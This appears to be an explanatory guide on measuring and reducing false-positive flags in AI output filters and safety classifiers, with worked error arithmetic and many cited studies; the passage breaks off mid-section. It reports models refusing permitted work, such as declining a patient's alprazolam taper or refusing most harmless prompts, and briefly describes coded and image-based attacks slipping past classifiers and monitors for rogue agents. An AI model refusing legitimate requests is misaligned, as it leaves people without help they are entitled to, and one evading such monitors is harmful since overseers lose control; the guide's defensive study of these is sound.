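# Avoiding false-positive safety flags in automated filters for model outputs

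## What an output filter does and when its flag is false

An output filter is one of the automated checks that companies usually place around the AI models they deploy. It is a program, separate from the model, that compares the model's text or proposed actions with a safety rule and raises a flag if the output appears to break the rule. Deciding what to do about a flag is a separate step. For example, Microsoft's *guardrails overview* explains that in Foundry, the company's service for building AI applications, a control on a model can either attach the finding to the output as a note or attach the note and also block the output.

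Many flags are false positives, meaning that the flagged output was acceptable under the policy when judged with all the relevant facts. Reducing false positives without letting real violations through requires knowing what kind of filter raised the flag, what input it received, and in what sense the flag was wrong.

### Where filters sit and how they work

Microsoft lets a filter run at four points: on the user's prompt, on the call that an agent (a model that acts through software tools) is about to make to a tool, on what the tool returns, and on the final output. Some filters check the prompt and output together, because a filter on the prompt can only predict what the answer will contain, and a filter that sees only the output lacks the context of who asked and why. Filters that check an agent's actions run before the action, because flagging a database deletion afterwards doesn't restore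 the data.

The simplest filters match words and patterns. *Medi-Gemma* (2026) describes a clinical decision support system that passes its outputs through a keyword filter. Such rules are predictable and take little compute, and anyone can find out why one fired, but they cover only the phrasings their author anticipated. In *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), a checker used text patterns to extract the drug, dose and timing from consumers' questions about over-the-counter medicines, then applied fixed dosing rules. It could process 16.5% of the questions, and it was right on 34.2% of those.

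A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. It typically gives each output a score and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold, which the operator can adjust. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of such classifiers, trained on more than 1.19 million samples. The training data include pairs of unsafe and harmless prompts with the same wording pattern (how to make a bomb, how to make a cake), so that the classifier would not learn to treat the verb "make" as a sign of danger.

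The most flexible filters are language models that read a written policy, which an operator can change without retraining the model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. It compares each proposed action with a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, then the user's request. These last two kinds of filter overlap, since one version of Qwen3Guard is a language model with the safety categories written into its instructions.

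### Flags and refusals

A model can also decline a request because of its training, with no filter involved. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) gave Claude Opus a question from a patient who had a ten-day supply of alprazolam left and wanted a tapering schedule. Alprazolam is a sedative that is dangerous to stop abruptly. The model declined to give a schedule in all five graded answers, but it gave one every time when the same case came as a consultation from a psychiatrist. Adjusting an output filter would not change this behaviour.

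From the outside, a filter's block and a model's own refusal are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a safety classifier stops a request to one of the company's newer models, the response is labeled "refusal", even though the classifier, not the model, made the decision. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), a report on a system for answering clinical questions, distinguishes the two. In 11 cases the provider's content filter silently returned nothing, and trying again usually worked. In 8 others the model itself wrote that it declined, and correction prompts did not help. A blank answer may be neither. Of 86 empty outputs that Gringras recorded from GPT-5.2, 85 had used up the output allowance.

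Confusing refusals with flags also distorts measurements. When *BioFirewall* (2026) tested language models as screeners of biological sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins but also with 38% of the harmless sequences. The share of real hazards that the screeners appear to catch differs about tenfold depending on whether such refusals are counted as hazard flags or excluded from the calculation.

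### The error measures

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are real violations. The numbers here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Acceptable outputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are real violations (20 of 1,000, or 2%). Recall is the share of real violations that the filter flags (18 of 20, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (18 of 67, or about 27%). Because violations are rare, nearly three in four flags are wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 5%.

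A clinical experiment shows how far apart these measures can lie. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), an AI judge labelled 44% of 120 medical answers unsafe, while the majority of the physicians who reviewed them found 6.7% unsafe, which is eight answers. The judge caught all eight, so its recall was 100%. Its precision was 15%. By those figures it flagged about 45 of the 112 acceptable answers, a false-positive rate of roughly 40%. Anyone shown only the recall would think the judge excellent. (It graded answers for research and did not guard a live system, but the arithmetic is the same.)

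These numbers are hard to interpret without a definition of what counts as a flag. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a detector for hidden instructions that try to hijack a model. The detector had three possible outcomes, which must be reduced to two to calculate a false-positive rate. Depending on how the third outcome is counted, the same run has either a false-positive rate of 11.70% and a recall of 94.77%, or a false-positive rate of 1.51% and a recall of 0.80%. Neither pair shows that 68.5% of all traffic went to a human reviewer.

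### Three ways a flag can be false

In a hypothetical hospital, a language model drafts clinical notes and a filter checks each draft before it enters the patient's chart. Under one rule, the filter flags any draft that mentions an opioid dose above the equivalent of 100 mg of oral morphine a day. The hospital adopted the rule to stop the model from proposing a dose that could suppress a patient's breathing. One morning the filter flags three drafts, all of them acceptable.

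One of them orders 15.0 mg of morphine a day, but the detector missed the decimal point and read 150. The rule can stay as it is, but the detector's handling of numbers, its training examples or its threshold needs repair. Opioids offer many chances for this sort of error because a filter has to convert doses of different drugs to a common scale. In *Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion*, Marton, Corpman and colleagues (2026) found that language models were mostly inaccurate at such conversions until the prompt included reference values. A filter that uses a language model for this step should have the conversion table in its instructions.

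Another draft records that a patient took 200 mg of morphine a day until a pain clinic weaned her off it last year. The detector correctly found a high dose, but the draft doesn't recommend one, so it fits the rule's wording but not its purpose. Rewriting the rule to cover doses the draft recommends would fix this. *Aletheia* (2026), a diagnostic support system for clinics with few resources, uses a similar refinement in a filter on the clinician's text. The filter acts only when it finds signs of both a request and a hazard, because a dose by itself could also appear in ordinary patient history. It made no errors on 21 test questions, which is an encouraging result from a very small test.

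A larger experiment on agents gives some idea of how much safe work an over-broad rule can block. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) examined guards that stop an agent from writing to a database when the data have changed since the agent looked. In 1,600 of the test cases, the change was irrelevant or left intact the condition that made the write safe, but the broadest guard blocked every one of these writes. A guard that tested the condition itself completed 74.4% of all 3,520 scripted decisions safely, compared with 29.0% for the broadest guard, and neither let an unsafe write through. That result holds for the conditions the experimenters had declared in advance. The narrower guard depends on that list being complete, and the experiment also measured the unsafe writes it let through when a clause was missing.

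The remaining draft continues a man on 200 mg of morphine a day. That dose would be dangerous for most patients, and a draft like this is usually a violation that the hospital wants to catch. Here, however, the dose is justified by the man's chart, which shows advanced cancer, many months on the same dose and an order from a palliative-care specialist. However carefully the filter reads the draft, it cannot distinguish him from someone taking an opioid for the first time. The filter therefore needs access to the chart and an exception under which it withdraws the flag, a step known as suppression. *BLUEmed* (2026), a system that looks for errors in clinical notes, has a rule of this type under which it does not treat a diagnosis as a mistake if the note contains laboratory results that confirm it. Similarly, a coding agent's upload may be routine if it goes to the team's private repository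 but a leak if it goes to a public one, so Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a filter that checks the destination first.

A filter can have the relevant facts and still fail to use them. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models change their judgment when a patient's details make a safety rule inapplicable. The models were better at applying rules than at recognising when a rule did not apply. In one case, the rule called for a lower dose of tramadol, an opioid, in older adults with severely impaired kidneys, but the patient's impairment was only moderate. The model first reached the right answer, then fell back on a general concern about the drug building up in the body.

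Diagnosis matters because the fix for one fault can do damage when applied to another. Raising the hospital's limit to 250 mg would clear the cancer patient's note, but it would also clear a note that starts a new patient on 200 mg. The diagnosis depends on how the rule is worded. If the hospital's rule had covered only doses that a draft recommends, the flag on the woman's history would have been a misreading, and the detector would have needed fixing. Simple detectors do make mistakes with history. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a keyword check that graded answers about hospital records was stricter than the physicians on 15 of 30 historical items and on 13 of 20 about family history.

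### False according to which policy

Whether a flag is false depends on the policy. The flag on the cancer patient's note is false if the policy permits established palliative doses, but correct if the policy requires a pharmacist to countersign every dose above the limit. A false-positive rate is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with the policy used to judge the flags.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether language models apply the criterion they are given. They had four models judge the same texts by three separate criteria: whether the text contains strongly offensive wording, whether its author intends harm, and whether it gives usable instructions for causing harm. A quoted threat in a news report, for example, might violate the wording criterion but not the intent criterion.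 When the intent and instructions criteria called for different answers, the models often gave the same one. Under the wording criterion, they tended to flag mild, joking or quoted language that the criterion explicitly excluded. On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the wording violations but classified only 63% of all the texts correctly. The correct labels came largely from another model's scores, which Zhang and colleagues present as an approximation, so the direction of the errors is more reliable than their exact size.

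The same dependence appears in benchmark scores. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* introduces a "controversial" label for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. An operator can treat that label as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On one public set of prompts, the largest model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another set, the same model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The mode that scored higher on each set was the one that better matched the policy behind that set's labels.

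Two careful reviewers can therefore disagree about a flag, because they may know different facts about the case or read a vague word in the policy differently. When two physicians scored 100 answers for Gringras, using one rubric for the harm done by leaving things out, their agreement was 0.578, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Reviewers don't always disagree that much. In the study of the over-strict AI judge, two clinicians agreed on 97.1% of the items they could assess. The researchers had excluded a third clinician's answers because this reviewer had called 87.8% of the items unsafe and given nearly identical reasons for most. Before blaming the policy for reviewers' differences, it helps to check that they did the work. Microsoft advises customers to confirm a suspected false positive by looking at the context and comparing the content with the written definition of the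 category. If changing the settings doesn't then resolve it, the company's guidance points to a problem in the policy definition or the model.

A flag can also apply the policy correctly and still do harm because the policy is poor. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes this point and also shows that some policies are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can sort every possible output correctly. If a model can produce any output, a guard that blocks every output forbidden by such a policy must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem doesn't give a false-positive rate, and most of the wrongly blocked outputs may be of no use to anyone.

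### What false flags cost

Operators often accept false flags deliberately. OpenAI tells users in *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* that it would rather catch too much than miss something harmful. One result is that users lose work, and specialists can lose more than others. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general test but 26% in a much harder one.

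Needless warnings also wear out the people who receive them. The best figures come from a similar case, the prompts that ask users to approve each action of a coding agent. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of them. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, people stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed altogether. Anthropic published these numbers to support its automated alternative, and an approval prompt is different from a classifier's flag. Still, users are in much the same position in both cases, because they see many warnings, nearly all about something harmless, and can turn them off.

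## Counting false flags

An operator should measure false flags before changing the filter, so that there is a baseline for judging whether the change helped. The practical effect of a false-positive rate also depends on how rare violations are and how many times the filter runs in a session, so the rate alone isn't enough.

### When violations are rare

In the earlier table, 2% of outputs were violations. Suppose instead that a filter checks 1,000,000 outputs, of which only 100 are violations. With 95% recall, it flags 95 of the violations. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 acceptable outputs. Only 95 of roughly 5,095 flags are correct, a precision of 1.9%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, leaves about 500 false flags and raises precision to only 16%.

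The general formula, with p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, is:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When p is very small, precision depends far more on f than on r. In the first case above, perfect recall would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%. For at least half of its flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag at most 95 acceptable outputs, or about one in 10,500.

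In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. He assumed a small installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting about ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught all of those records could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson also thought that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half of its alarms were false, but he based this on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

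Precision measured on a test set is a poor guide to precision on live traffic unless violations are equally common in both. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for rogue AI agents, reports a language-model judge with a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. In the test, 8.1% of cases were rogue, which gives a precision of about 60%. *StepShield* treats that prevalence as realistic. If only one case in 10,000 were rogue, about one in 590 of the judge's flags would be correct. The test also included a pattern-based guard with a recall of 86%, but it flagged 78% of the harmless cases too. Its precision was 8.9%, barely above the 8.1% expected from flagging cases at random.

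### Long sessions

Coding agents and long conversations raise a different problem because the filter runs repeatedly for the same user. Suppose it makes 200 checks in a session, each with a 0.4% chance of a false flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false flags is 0.996 to the power of 200, or about 45%, so the user has about a 55% chance of at least one. To reduce that to 5%, the operator would have to cut the rate per check to about 0.026%, or one in 3,900.

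Errors within a session are probably correlated, since its outputs tend to share a subject and vocabulary. Correlation doesn't change the average of 0.8 false flags per session, but it changes who receives them. Suppose a tenth of all sessions are about toxicology, and the filter wrongly flags 4% of the outputs in these sessions and makes no mistakes elsewhere. The overall rate is still 0.4%, but the filter now interrupts only about 10% of sessions, with an average of eight false flags in each toxicology session. At the other extreme, if no session had more than one false flag, 80% of sessions would have one. The 55% figure is therefore only a rough guide, and it's better to count interrupted sessions directly and break the count down by type of user.

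Conversation length can also distort comparisons between users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used language models to detect emotional cues in conversations, such as a user seeking comfort. In a 28-day trial with 981 participants, they counted a cue as present in a conversation if the classifier found it in any message, so longer conversations had more chances of a false positive. These cues are not safety violations, but safety flags counted this way would have the same problem.

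Their correction starts from a standard conversation length of K messages. For a conversation with N classified messages, of which m are positive, the adjusted score is the chance that K messages drawn at random would include at least one positive:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. A conversation with fewer than K messages keeps its original score of 1 or 0. If K is 20, for example, a 200-message conversation with one positive message scores 0.1 instead of 1.

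With the adjustment, the heaviest users scored relatively lower, as expected from their longer conversations, but the pattern across levels of use stayed similar. Phang and colleagues reported unadjusted scores by default because those scores are simpler to interpret. An operator could use the same correction to compare light and heavy users of a filtered service. The correction would be a poor basis for deciding what to do about one session, because it discounts a single genuine violation among 200 messages as heavily as a single false flag.

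### Reported rates that mislead

An operator can measure the share of traffic that a filter flags without labelling any outputs. This share is close to the false-positive rate when violations are rare (0.51% and 0.5% in the first example above), and it is an upper limit on that rate for any filter that flags violations more often than acceptable outputs. But the share also depends on how common violations are and how many of them the filter catches. If an attacker added 10,000 violations to the million outputs, the number of flags would nearly triple while the false-positive rate stayed the same. If a careless change halved the filter's recall, the total would fall by only about 48 flags, too few for anyone watching the total to notice.

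People also use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of flags that are wrong. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from monitors that watch AI agents, across four combinations of dataset and monitor. In each combination, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were for safe runs. The paper calls this a high false-positive rate, but it is one minus the precision. Calculating the false-positive rate would also require the number of safe runs that raised no alarm. In the example with 100 violations in a million outputs, the filter has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but 98% of its flags are wrong, so the two figures differ by a factor of nearly 200.

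The detector in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, described earlier, could allow a text, deny it or send it to a human reviewer, so its false-positive rate could be calculated in two ways. Its developers audited it on 5,000 texts, 1,521 of them harmless. One version sent doubtful cases straight to human review. In another, a small language model checked some of them first and could turn a referral into a denial.

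| Verdict | Harmless texts, no model review | Attacks, no model review | Harmless texts, with model review | Attacks, with model review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 1,343 | 182 | 1,343 | 182 |
| Sent to human review | 155 | 3,269 | 106 | 1,826 |
| Denied | 23 | 28 | 72 | 1,471 |

The version without model review flagged 178 of 1,521 harmless texts (11.70%) if referrals count as flags, and 23 (1.51%) if only denials do. It sent 68.5% of all texts to reviewers, partly because about 70% of the test set were attacks. It referred only about 10% of the harmless texts, which is a better guide for a service whose traffic is nearly all harmless.

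If referrals count as flags, adding the model changes neither the false-positive rate nor the recall. But the system now denies three times as many harmless texts without human review, and the review queue shrinks from 68.5% to 38.6% of traffic. The model also classified 57 harmless texts and 33 attacks as not malicious, but another rule kept all 90 in review. Whether that rule is too cautious depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false flag.

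Even the 1.51% has little to do with how well the system detects attacks in its input. All 23 false denials came from a check designed for responses. The test set contained no responses, so the system ran this check on the first 100 characters of each input, where it mostly matched words such as "password". One denied input was a question about how to reset a forgotten password. The developers found this only by reading the recorded reasons for individual decisions, so it helps to log which component raised each flag and what text it received.

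Reported results can also credit a filter with refusals that the model would have made anyway. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted blocks by the filter separately from the model's own refusals, for filters that check the prompt. Whenever such a filter blocked a prompt, a fixed refusal message replaced the model's answer. The researchers counted the filter's blocks by looking for that exact message and used an AI judge to count the model's own refusals among the remaining answers.

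Experimenters tested one text classifier in front of two models, with 100 harmful prompts in each condition. When the prompts were in a coded form, the classifier blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the classifier produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. It produced none when the harmful text was inside an image, which it couldn't read. Its share rose to 99% when the experimenters showed it the plain request behind the coded one, which a deployed filter would never see. A results table that listed only total refusals would not show these differences in the classifier's share.

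These shares show which component issued each refusal, but the model might also have refused many of the prompts that the classifier blocked. Checking this requires a run without the classifier. Adding the classifier reduced successful coded attacks by 9 to 20 percentage points compared with such a run, though the smallest of the four reductions could have been due to chance.

False refusals caused by a defence should also be counted separately from those the model makes on its own. When Zhang, Guan and colleagues attached an irrelevant image to harmless prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 81% of them with a defence that rechecks the model's answers and 79% with no defence. Someone who saw only the first figure might waste time adjusting the defence, when nearly all of the refusals came from the model.

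### Building a benign test set

A filter that flags everything has perfect recall, so a test set also needs acceptable outputs to show how many the filter wrongly flags. In the tests by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, the configuration with the best safety score on Google's Gemini models refused between 74% and 100% of harmless prompts.

The set should start with a random sample of ordinary traffic, because only such a sample can estimate how often typical users encounter false flags. If the filter can suppress its own flags, the operator should sample the suppressed ones too. Ordinary traffic contains few difficult cases, so the set also needs examples that are worded like violations but comply with the policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly available classifier, argues that many synthetic safety datasets contain too few of these.

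The choice between ordinary and hard cases can matter more than the choice of filter. Zhang, Guan and colleagues ran three filters on 100 ordinary harmless prompts and 100 that a benchmark's creators had selected for difficulty:

| Filter | Ordinary prompts blocked | Hard prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 13 | 78 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 | 10 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 14 | 76 |

The researchers treat the hard set as a worst case and warn against reading its results as a deployment rate. Averaging the two columns would be no better, because the result would depend mainly on how many hard prompts the tester happened to include. The operator should report each group separately.

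Expert material should have its own group. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that a classifier not trained for the task flagged 85 of 238 legitimate legal and compliance questions, or 35.7%. A typical question is whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime. The chemistry results in *Constitutional Classifiers* show a similar pattern. For the hospital's opioid filter, this group would include notes from palliative care, pain clinics and addiction services. Each note should come with the patient's chart if the filter will have access to charts in use. The tests of hard and expert material above used prompts, so an operator of an output filter can reuse the questions but still has to collect the model's answers to them.

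Test builders often enlarge a small collection by placing the same texts in templates. In the audit of the prompt-injection defence, 65.6% of the 5,000 texts were in one of five fixed wrappers. Four of these contained phrases such as "hidden instruction" and appeared only around attacks, while the fifth appeared only around harmless texts. A rule based only on the wrapper caught 72.8% of the attacks with no false positives, which was better than a set of 93 hand-written patterns. The harmless wrapper also made the defence look more accurate. When the developers tested 747 harmless texts both ways, the system flagged 21.2% without the wrapper but only 3.2% with it. Templates are less of a problem if test builders use the same ones for acceptable and violating texts and report the results for the original texts separately.

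The order of the test cases can also affect the results. The same system used different thresholds while it was warming up, and it denied some attacks early in the run but sent identical text to review later. An operator can check for this by repeating some cases at different points in the test. Keeping the test set away from anyone tuning the filter also helps. This system's developers chose its thresholds using the same texts they later tested it on, and they acknowledge that the results are optimistic.

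At least two people should label every case independently, using the written policy and the same record, without seeing the filter's verdict. Someone else can then settle their disagreements. The developers in the audit instead kept the labels that came with their source texts. When they read eight randomly chosen false positives, they found that one was a mislabeled request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, which the filter had correctly flagged. Labeling errors like this matter most for good filters. Suppose a filter has a recall of 95% and a true false-positive rate of 0.05%, and one in every 1,000 cases labeled acceptable is really a violation. The filter will flag nearly all of those violations, so its measured false-positive rate will be about 0.145%, almost three times the true rate.

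When the operator changes the filter, they should run both versions on the same cases, because the totals alone don't show which errors changed. The audited system had 178 false positives, 86 more than a simpler rule engine's 92. It flagged 143 harmless texts that the rule engine had passed and passed 57 that the rule engine had flagged. Anyone trying to repair the system would want to read both groups.

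Every rate also needs an interval, because small test sets can't measure small rates precisely. Llama Guard 3 blocked one of 100 ordinary prompts, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions that works with small counts, runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. An operator who finds no false flags in 6,000 independent outputs can claim, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.05%. Copies and variants of the same text, or several outputs from one session, add less information than new texts do. In the audit, the 5,000 texts amounted to at most 1,286 independent groups. The interval around the 11.70% false-positive rate was 10.2% to 13.4% when the developers treated every text as independent, and 9.6% to 13.9% when they resampled whole groups.

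## Finding the cause and retuning the detector

A detector that wrongly flags acceptable outputs may need new training data, more input, a different way of combining scores or a new threshold, depending on the cause. Raising the threshold is the easiest change, but it lowers recall for every kind of violation, including those the detector already detected well.

### Diagnosing a flag

The simplest test is to change one thing in a flagged text and run the filter again. In the hospital, rewriting "15.0 mg" as "15 mg" would clear the draft and show that the detector misreads decimals. Similar tests can identify five other common causes.

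| Cause | Test | Remedy | Risk to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | Replace the word with a neutral synonym | Train on harmless and harmful texts that share the word | The detector may start to ignore violations that contain it |
| Topic mistaken for harm | Keep the topic but remove any advice or approval | Add harmless discussions of the topic to the training data | Harmful advice in an educational tone may pass |
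| Expert material unlike the training data | Compare flag rates across fields | Add harmless expert examples or use a larger classifier | Violations in expert language may pass |
| Output read without its prompt | Run the filter again with the prompt attached | Use a classifier that reads both | A false explanation in the prompt may excuse a violation |
| One high score in a long text | Look at the score at each position | Average neighbouring scores | Very short violations may pass |

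An operator should run the test on several dozen flags of the same kind before retraining anything. A single flag may disappear just because its score was close to the threshold.

Asking the filter which words led to the flag is less reliable. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 18 guard models (classifiers built to check prompts and outputs) to label texts as safe or unsafe and quote the evidence. The model that quoted best had F1 scores of 84% to 88% for its labels, but only 12% to 15% for matching its quotations to the reference passages. The matching scores are probably too low, because other language models chose most of the reference passages and a text may contain several suitable ones, but a guard's quotation is still weak evidence of what caused its flag.

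Some apparent errors may be correct flags on mislabeled texts, as in the audit of the prompt-injection defence. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a small guard model, reports that a notable portion of the model's false positives had debatable labels. Retraining on such cases could teach a detector to let violations through.

### Trigger words and sensitive topics

Researchers first studied trigger words mainly as a problem with chat models. XSTest (2024) is a test set that contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench (2024) also tests for needless refusals. Because both mostly measure whether a model refuses, those results don't show how a separate filter performs. Developers of guard models now run XSTest's prompts through their classifiers too. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports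 that its guard flagged 4.80% of the harmless ones.

A related guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) had a lower false-positive rate on XSTest, but it flagged 9.05% of the harmless prompts in the WildJailbreak benchmark. Its precision on WildJailbreak could still reach 99.03% only because harmful prompts outnumbered harmless ones by more than nine to one.

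*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) shows the effect of trigger words more directly, using harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words typical of attempts to hijack a model. Granite, a guard from IBM, flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54%, which is only four prompts. Its average confidence in those four flags was 78%, so a slightly higher threshold would probably not have removed most of them.

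Google's ShieldGemma flagged none of these prompts, but a detector that rarely flags anything will have few false positives. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards, including two versions of ShieldGemma, on material from eight fields. Neither version caught more than 1% of the violations in finance.

Detectors can also flag text because of its subject alone. *GLiGuard* sometimes flagged ordinary conversations about family gatherings or romantic interest because the model failed to distinguish mentioning a sensitive subject from endorsing harm.

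Even if the detector is trained on harmless examples of the same kind, it may learn to flag texts for the words they contain. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested a model trained to resist hijacking, partly on harmless security documents labeled as safe. The model refused 3.3% to 6.7% of ordinary texts containing words such as "ignore" or "override", but 45% to 65% of harmless texts that combined these words with security vocabulary. Another model refused about 70% of each group, including an instruction on how to ignore whitespace when comparing versions of a file. The tests covered the models themselves rather than separate filters, and used only 61 harmless texts, but a filter could learn the same shortcut from similar training.

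*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows that a detector's false positives can depend heavily on the balance of its training examples. Qwen3Guard was retrained on requests worded at several levels of directness. When only the harmful requests had indirect versions, the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of danger. Adding indirect versions of harmless requests lowered the false-positive rate on such text to 1.1%, while recall on one group of harmful requests stayed at 89%.

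After the same retraining, the guard also flagged 9% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, up from 0.4%, because none of its harmless training examples had such words. In one version of the experiment, adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones cut recall to 4%, because the guard learned to disregard that style of wording even in harmful requests. An operator who adds harmless examples should therefore add violations in the same style, then measure recall on other violations in that style.

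### Expert material

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company reduced false positives in filters for weapons-related content. The filters learn from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model generates examples for each topic, and Anthropic trains one classifier on prompts and another on outputs.

An early prototype, which Anthropic had tuned to miss as little as possible, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then greatly expanded the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and varied the training examples more, while keeping the same forbidden topics. The improved version had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. Anthropic later trained classifiers for chemical weapons alone. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, these added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate (about 19 conversations, with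 a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 0.24% to 0.59%). Three ways of prompting a larger model to do the same job each added more refusals.

That average doesn't show the gap between easy and hard chemistry questions. The classifiers had false-positive rates of 1.50% on MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26.05% on the harder GPQA. Anthropic also tested 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The protected model refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic.

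Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false flags on both academic tests when Anthropic held robustness constant. This suggests that small classifiers aren't capable enough at advanced chemistry to distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones. However, Anthropic compared them at only 20% robustness, whereas its full system blocked 95% of held-out attacks, so the improvement may be different at a useful level of protection.

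Kang and colleagues found that larger guards don't always do better. Meta's smaller version of Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 score of 0.485, compared with 0.423 for one about eight times its size. But a detector can raise its F1 score by flagging indiscriminately. In one group of human-resources cases, the small guard caught 46% of the violations, but its scores imply that it also flagged about 46% of the acceptable texts, which is no better than chance. The larger guard caught only 18% of the violations but flagged between 11% and 12% of the acceptable texts. The F1 comparison is therefore a poor reason to choose the smaller model when the goal is to reduce false positives.

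The list of permitted topics is easier to copy than the larger classifier. Anthropic's list had three groups:

- harmless chemistry, such as how batteries work or how to store household chemicals
- harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID
- everyday requests unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening advice

The fake ID request may break another rule, but a chemical-weapons filter that flags it is wrong under its own policy. Removing any of the three groups from training made the classifiers worse. Including the examples generated from the list helped the classifiers catch more attacks at the same false-positive limits, improving robustness by more than 40%.

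In preliminary experiments, Anthropic also reduced false positives by finding topics that one version of its filter flagged too often, then adding them to the permitted list and retraining. The hospital could do the same with notes from palliative care. The examples have to be clearly acceptable, though. Anthropic left out one batch of supposedly harmless training examples because they were too close to the forbidden topics and made the labels unreliable.

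The starting model also matters. Classifiers that Anthropic built from a model with general safety training did worse than those built from a model without it, probably because that training covered a broader range of harms than the filter's rule. For example, a safety-trained model might treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous when the rule covers only chemical weapons.

### Reading the output with its prompt

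"Kill the child first, then the parent" is normal advice about stuck computer processes, but a filter that receives only the output can't check whether the question was about them.

In a follow-up paper from January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic replaced its separate prompt and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt, then checks each new part of the answer together with the prompt. Anthropic mainly wanted to catch harmful answers that look innocent on their own, but refusals fell too. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic, while a version of the older design built for comparison refused 0.073%. The two systems protected different models, and each figure comes from that system's first week in use, so the extra context may not explain the whole difference. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

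Kang and colleagues found a similar advantage for context. After they excluded the weakest guards, 12 of the remaining 14 had higher F1 scores on conversations about code than on single statements or instructions, and 13 did in cybersecurity. However, F1 doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer false flags.

Adding the prompt to the filter's input can also cause a new error. When a model properly refuses a harmful request, the filter might flag the refusal because the request looks dangerous. *TRACE* contains many exchanges with an unsafe prompt and a safe answer. An operator who starts showing prompts to an output filter should add such refusals to the benign test set.

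### One high score in a long text

Many output filters give a score after each token (a word or part of a word) so they can stop a harmful answer before it is complete. If one score above the threshold is enough for a flag, long answers, like long sessions, are more likely to be falsely flagged. If errors are independent and each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a falsely high score, the risk of a false flag is about 1% for 1,000 tokens and about 39% for 50,000.

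*Constitutional Classifiers++* deals with this in a linear probe, a small classifier that takes as input the internal activations of the model it monitors. The model already computes these numbers as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, Anthropic averages the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens.

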